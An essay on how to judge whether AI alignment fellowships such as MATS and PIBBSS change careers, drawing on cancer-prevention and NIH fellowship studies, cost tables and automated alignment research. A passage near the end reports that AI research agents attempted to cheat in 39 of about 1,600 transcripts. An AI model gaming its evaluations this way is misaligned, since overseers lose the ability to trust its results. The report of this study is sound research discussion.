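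Academic credit affects the same people. The most common publication among MATS's respondents was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written, but a junior academic also needs papers in her own discipline. Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan's work on social norms appeared at AAMAS in 2024, the year after Oldenburg's fellowship. A conference paper like this can count towards an academic career, so a researcher does not have to choose between her alignment work and her next job. Leaving a department temporarily can have other drawbacks. One MATS alum said that going away to do something unrelated to their PhD had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor.

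Some participants should leave the field. One respondent to MATS's survey said the program had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, and wondered if this was "a realization for the better." An economist may discover after three months that her methods do not apply to language models, or that she does not enjoy the work. If she returns to economics, the program's retention rate falls, but she avoids spending several years on research that does not suit her.

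## How could anyone tell whether a program made the difference?

Retention figures include people who would have moved into alignment without the program. To estimate the program's effect, an organiser has to work out what her fellows would have done if she had turned them down, which she can never observe directly.

Most of what alignment programs publish probably makes them look more effective than they are. People apply because they are already interested, and most of PIBBSS's first fellows knew about AI risk beforehand. Organisers then pick the applicants who seem most likely to contribute, and later judge how much of the contribution was due to the program, as PIBBSS's staff did after its first summer. Successes are also easier to find, because programs mention an alumna who joins Anthropic in their next appeal to donors, while one who returns to chemistry may go unnoticed.

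### A comparison from cancer research

The US National Cancer Institute has a similar problem with its Cancer Prevention Fellowship. Since 1987 it has recruited biologists, behavioural scientists, doctors and others to a subject that no single discipline covers. Fellows get up to four years of mentored research, and a master's degree in public health if they need one.

*Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* (Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues, 2015) compared 119 former fellows with 85 applicants who were interviewed but did not get a place. All 85 had done a postdoc elsewhere. Of the former fellows, 52.1% spent more than half their working time on cancer prevention, compared with 15.3% of the unsuccessful applicants.

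The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who do not. The ratio of the two groups' odds is therefore:

(52.1 / 47.9) / (15.3 / 84.7) ≈ 6.0

Before adjustment, fellows were 3.4 times as likely to work mainly in the field. After adjusting for age, discipline, employer and other differences, the team estimated an odds ratio of 4.99 (95% confidence interval 1.91 to 13.0), which does not mean that fellows were five times as likely to do so.

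Fellows and unsuccessful interviewees make a good comparison because they were so similar when they applied. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Prevention Fellowship Program*, the institute receives more than 100 applications a year, interviews about 25 people and takes 10 to 15. An unsuccessful interviewee was therefore in the top quarter of applicants and had about an even chance of getting in.

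But the interviewers may have preferred candidates with a firmer interest in prevention, who would have been more likely to stay in the field even without the fellowship. Among people who had left the field, 22 of 38 unsuccessful applicants said their interests had changed, compared with two of 14 former fellows. The fellowship may have kept people interested, or the interviewers may have picked people whose interest would have lasted anyway. Statistical adjustment can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody recorded how interested each candidate was at the interview.

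Faupel-Badger and colleagues also suspected that former fellows might count more of their work as cancer prevention because they had spent years among people who called it that. Alumni of an alignment fellowship could easily do the same. Missing replies are a smaller worry. Only 59% of former fellows and 43% of applicants answered, but even if none of the missing fellows worked mainly in the field, 30% of all former fellows would still do so, about twice the share among the applicants who replied.

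Adjusting for employer may have made the effect look too small. About 40% of the former fellows worked at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the cancer institute's parent agency, compared with 11% of the applicants. If the fellowship helped the fellows get those jobs, the adjustment removed part of its effect.

### A smaller gap ten years later

Sherrer, Faupel-Badger and colleagues repeated the survey in 2024 and added more recent cohorts (*Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program*, 2026). This time 49.2% of former fellows spent at least half their time on cancer prevention, compared with 30.6% of applicants, so the gap had fallen from 37 percentage points to 19.

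Only 52 of the 320 applicants the team could contact (16%) replied, compared with more than 70% of the former fellows. Sherrer and colleagues think applicants with good careers were the most likely to answer. If so, the true gap is probably wider than 19 points, but relying on either figure would be risky.

Their results also suggest that people from outside the field benefit most. Among people without training in epidemiology, a subject close to cancer prevention, former fellows had six times the applicants' odds of working mainly in cancer prevention. Among people with that training, fellows did no better than applicants. If alignment works the same way, fellowships matter most for people from distant fields, who are also the hardest to help. But only 21 applicants lacked epidemiology training, and the confidence interval for the sixfold odds runs from 1.2 to 30.2. Some fellows may also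 have learned their epidemiology during the fellowship.

### Why rejected applicants are an imperfect comparison

Other biomedical evaluations have found smaller effects or had trouble isolating them. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023) compared winners of an NIH postdoctoral fellowship with unsuccessful applicants who had similar review scores and other characteristics. The fellowship raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points.

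Winning research money is a different outcome from staying in a field, so this does not contradict the cancer studies. Rejected applicants could find another postdoc, so Heggeness and colleagues were mostly comparing one kind of training with another. The same would happen in alignment if a physicist rejected by PIBBSS joined MATS instead. PIBBSS's own effect on her would be close to zero, but without any such programs she might never have entered the field.

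Pion and Cordray (2008), in *The Burroughs Wellcome Career Award in the Biomedical Sciences*, used propensity scoring to study an award for young scientists. This method estimates each applicant's chance of winning from what is known about them, then compares winners and losers with similar chances. Winners did better at getting faculty posts and major grants, but Pion and Cordray found it "nearly impossible" to remove all the effects of selection.

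Rejection can also change what people do. According to *Early-career setback and future career impact*, scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant later outperformed those who narrowly won one, although they received an average of $0.29 million less from the NIH over the next five years. A rejected alignment applicant might work harder to get in, or decide that she isn't wanted in the field. So her later career is only a rough guide to what a fellow would have done if the program had never existed.

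### Physicists and mathematicians in biology

The Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a private American foundation, attempted something closer to what PIBBSS does. In the mid-1990s, biologists were collecting far more genetic and cellular data than they could analyse. Between 1996 and 2000, the fund chose ten training programs to bring physicists, mathematicians, chemists and engineers into biology. It also wanted universities to keep supporting such work after its grants ended.

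*Early Career Outcomes*, by Sung, Sankaran and colleagues, describes programs that each had two directors, one from biology and one from another science. The fund strongly encouraged two mentors per trainee and did not tie a trainee's money to a single department, so she could belong to two research groups at once. This is more help than most alignment fellowships offer, since a PIBBSS fellow's mentor usually represents only the field she is entering.

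Many scientists at the time feared that people with this training would fit neither discipline and find no academic job. In 2007 and 2008 the team contacted 367 former trainees. Of the 221 who replied, 152 had finished a PhD. Of the 92 in permanent jobs, 75 worked in academia, 60 of them in tenured or tenure-track posts. The training had evidently not ruined their careers, though trainees who had struggled may have been less willing to send in a CV.

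Of the 152, 90% described their current work as interdisciplinary. The team also had an outside rater judge, from titles and journals, whether the five latest papers by each of 70 alumni in academic posts combined biology with another science. For 54 of the 70, at least three of the five papers did.

None of this shows that the training caused the move. Sung and colleagues had no comparison group of similar scientists who missed out, and they call their results a baseline, not a comparative evaluation. Physicists had good reasons to move into biology in those years regardless of who funded them, just as many researchers have moved towards AI since chatbots became popular. More than a third of the 152 had PhDs in biology or in subjects that already combined it with another science, such as biophysics. Burroughs Wellcome Fund's *Early Career Outcomes*, a short web page introducing the report,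 still credits the grants with "long-term and profound impact".

### How an alignment program could be tested

PIBBSS could combine the best parts of these studies at little cost. In 2022 it interviewed about 40 people for 20 places, so about 20 came close to joining. Someone who did not know which of the 40 became fellows could check public pages to see whether each person now works mainly on alignment. Nobody would have to answer a survey, so people who had left the field would be as easy to count as those who had stayed.

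One cohort would be too small to show whether a program made the difference. In an invented example, 8 of 20 fellows and 4 of 20 unsuccessful interviewees now work mainly on alignment. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 48, so the program might have had no effect. With the same proportions over five cohorts, the interval would narrow to between 8 and 32 points.

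Organisers could also control for the interviewers' preferences by holding a lottery for some places. Most selection committees have a few applicants they cannot rank. PIBBSS could ask mentors which of these they would be willing to supervise, then fill the last places at random from that group. If the winners later stayed in alignment more often than the losers, the interviewers' judgement could not be the reason.

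Review scores are a weaker substitute for a lottery. Evaluators sometimes compare people just above a cut-off with those just below it, but Heggeness and colleagues found that this method did not suit the NIH fellowship. There, staff made a second decision based on their institute's priorities and could pass over a proposal with a good score. Mentors at PIBBSS have a similar final say.

A study of careers would still not measure the transfer of ideas. To assess that, an organiser could ask the alignment researchers who use a fellow's work whether they had been pursuing anything similar, and how long they would have needed to find it themselves.

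### What the programs cost

A donor who knew the size of the effect would still need to know its price. The known figures cover different things.

| Figure | What it buys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | One more PIBBSS fellow for three months | Mentors' time, and the staff PIBBSS would employ anyway |
| $50,000 | One PIBBSS affiliate for six months | Further support after six months, and probably the engineers who help |
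| $1,433,000 | The Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes | How much went to each, and any other money the Center spent |

Adding one more fellow costs much less than the average per fellow, because the organisation is already funded. The smallest budget PIBBSS proposed to donors in early 2025 was $1.2 million for a year, with ten fellows, an average of four technical staff and two reading groups. At $30,000 each, the fellows would account for a quarter of it. Dividing the whole budget by ten gives $120,000 per fellow, but this overstates the cost of the fellowship alone, since the money also pays for other research.

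Open Philanthropy funded the philosophers through a grant that also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness (keeping AI systems reliable when someone tries to make them fail) and for prizes at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The grant provided at most about $120,000 for each of the dozen or so philosophers, and the basic stipend was $60,000. The true cost per philosopher was probably between those two figures, unless the Center added its own money.

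All these figures also omit the loss to the home field. A neuroscientist who spends the summer on alignment does no neuroscience, and if she never returns, her old department loses whatever she would have discovered there.

### What one more researcher might cost

Suppose a program spends $30,000 on each of 20 fellows, a total of $600,000, and eight of them stay in alignment. An organiser could advertise a cost of $75,000 for each researcher who stayed, but the cost of each additional researcher depends on how many of the eight would have entered the field without the program.

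| Would have come anyway | Additional researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 4 | $150,000 |
| 6 | 2 | $300,000 |

The program's published record would look the same in all three cases, although the last costs three times as much as the first. At $120,000 per fellow, each cost would be four times as high.

The two surveys of the cancer fellowship show how hard it is to choose a row. If the unsuccessful applicants in the 2015 paper are a fair guide, about 29% of the fellows who stayed would have stayed without the fellowship, making the cost in this example about $106,000. The 2024 survey implies 62%, or about $198,000.

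Even a correct count of additional researchers can misstate a program's effect. A fellow who would have come anyway may arrive a year sooner, a benefit the table doesn't count. But if a fellow takes a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have had, the field gains nobody. This is a particular risk with junior recruits, since employers told MATS Research that they already had plenty. Grants need the same test, because some may pay for research the applicant had already planned.

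### Is slow recruitment still worth it?

Recruiting from other fields takes time to produce research. One project from PIBBSS's 2022 fellowship appeared at a conference in 2024. If a fellow who starts in Cape Town this November takes as long, her first paper will come out in late 2028, and by then AI systems may do much of the work she is learning to do.

AI agents already do some alignment research. In August 2026 Anthropic published results from agents that ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong). *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the method. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train the model, ran the training for about half an hour and received a score. Five agents worked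 on each fault at once, for up to 48 hours, and could build on each other's results.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of that gap, depending on the fault. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts, which inflates its score. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. Anthropic also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, and did not test whether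 the improvements would survive extensive further training.

The study can be read as evidence that slow recruitment has become a poor investment. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so the money for one more PIBBSS fellow would buy 7,500 agent hours, not counting computing for the experiments. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results. Originality may not be a safe reason to recruit outsiders either, because when the team accepted only unusual proposals on two of the faults, an AI judge rated the winning methods as more novel than the human ones.

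The other reading is that people from other fields are becoming more useful. The agents could make progress because each fault already had public benchmarks, so somebody had decided what counts as deception and how to measure it. Chen and colleagues expect people to keep choosing or building the benchmarks, and philosophers and psychologists have relevant skills. The agents also relied heavily on published work, and 98% of their proposals on sycophancy used one known technique. A theorist who cannot program may soon need less help from an engineer, because an agent can run her experiments.

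The study did not cover problems where people cannot easily check the answer, such as scalable oversight. Working on such problems may not protect newcomers for long. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Claude looked for ways to use weak models to supervise stronger ones. This was the first topic on OpenAI's list for its Superalignment grants.

For now, the first reading seems right for newcomers whom a program would spend a year or two training as ordinary machine-learning experimenters. The second reading fits people who can explain what a system should be tested for or how human supervisors make mistakes. They can start contributing before they learn to train a network.

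An evaluation also has to produce results soon enough to be useful. A lottery starting with the next cohort would need about five years of fellows, plus time to see who stayed in the field. Comparing past fellows with other past interviewees is less rigorous, but someone with PIBBSS's old interview list could start now, because four years have passed since its first summer.
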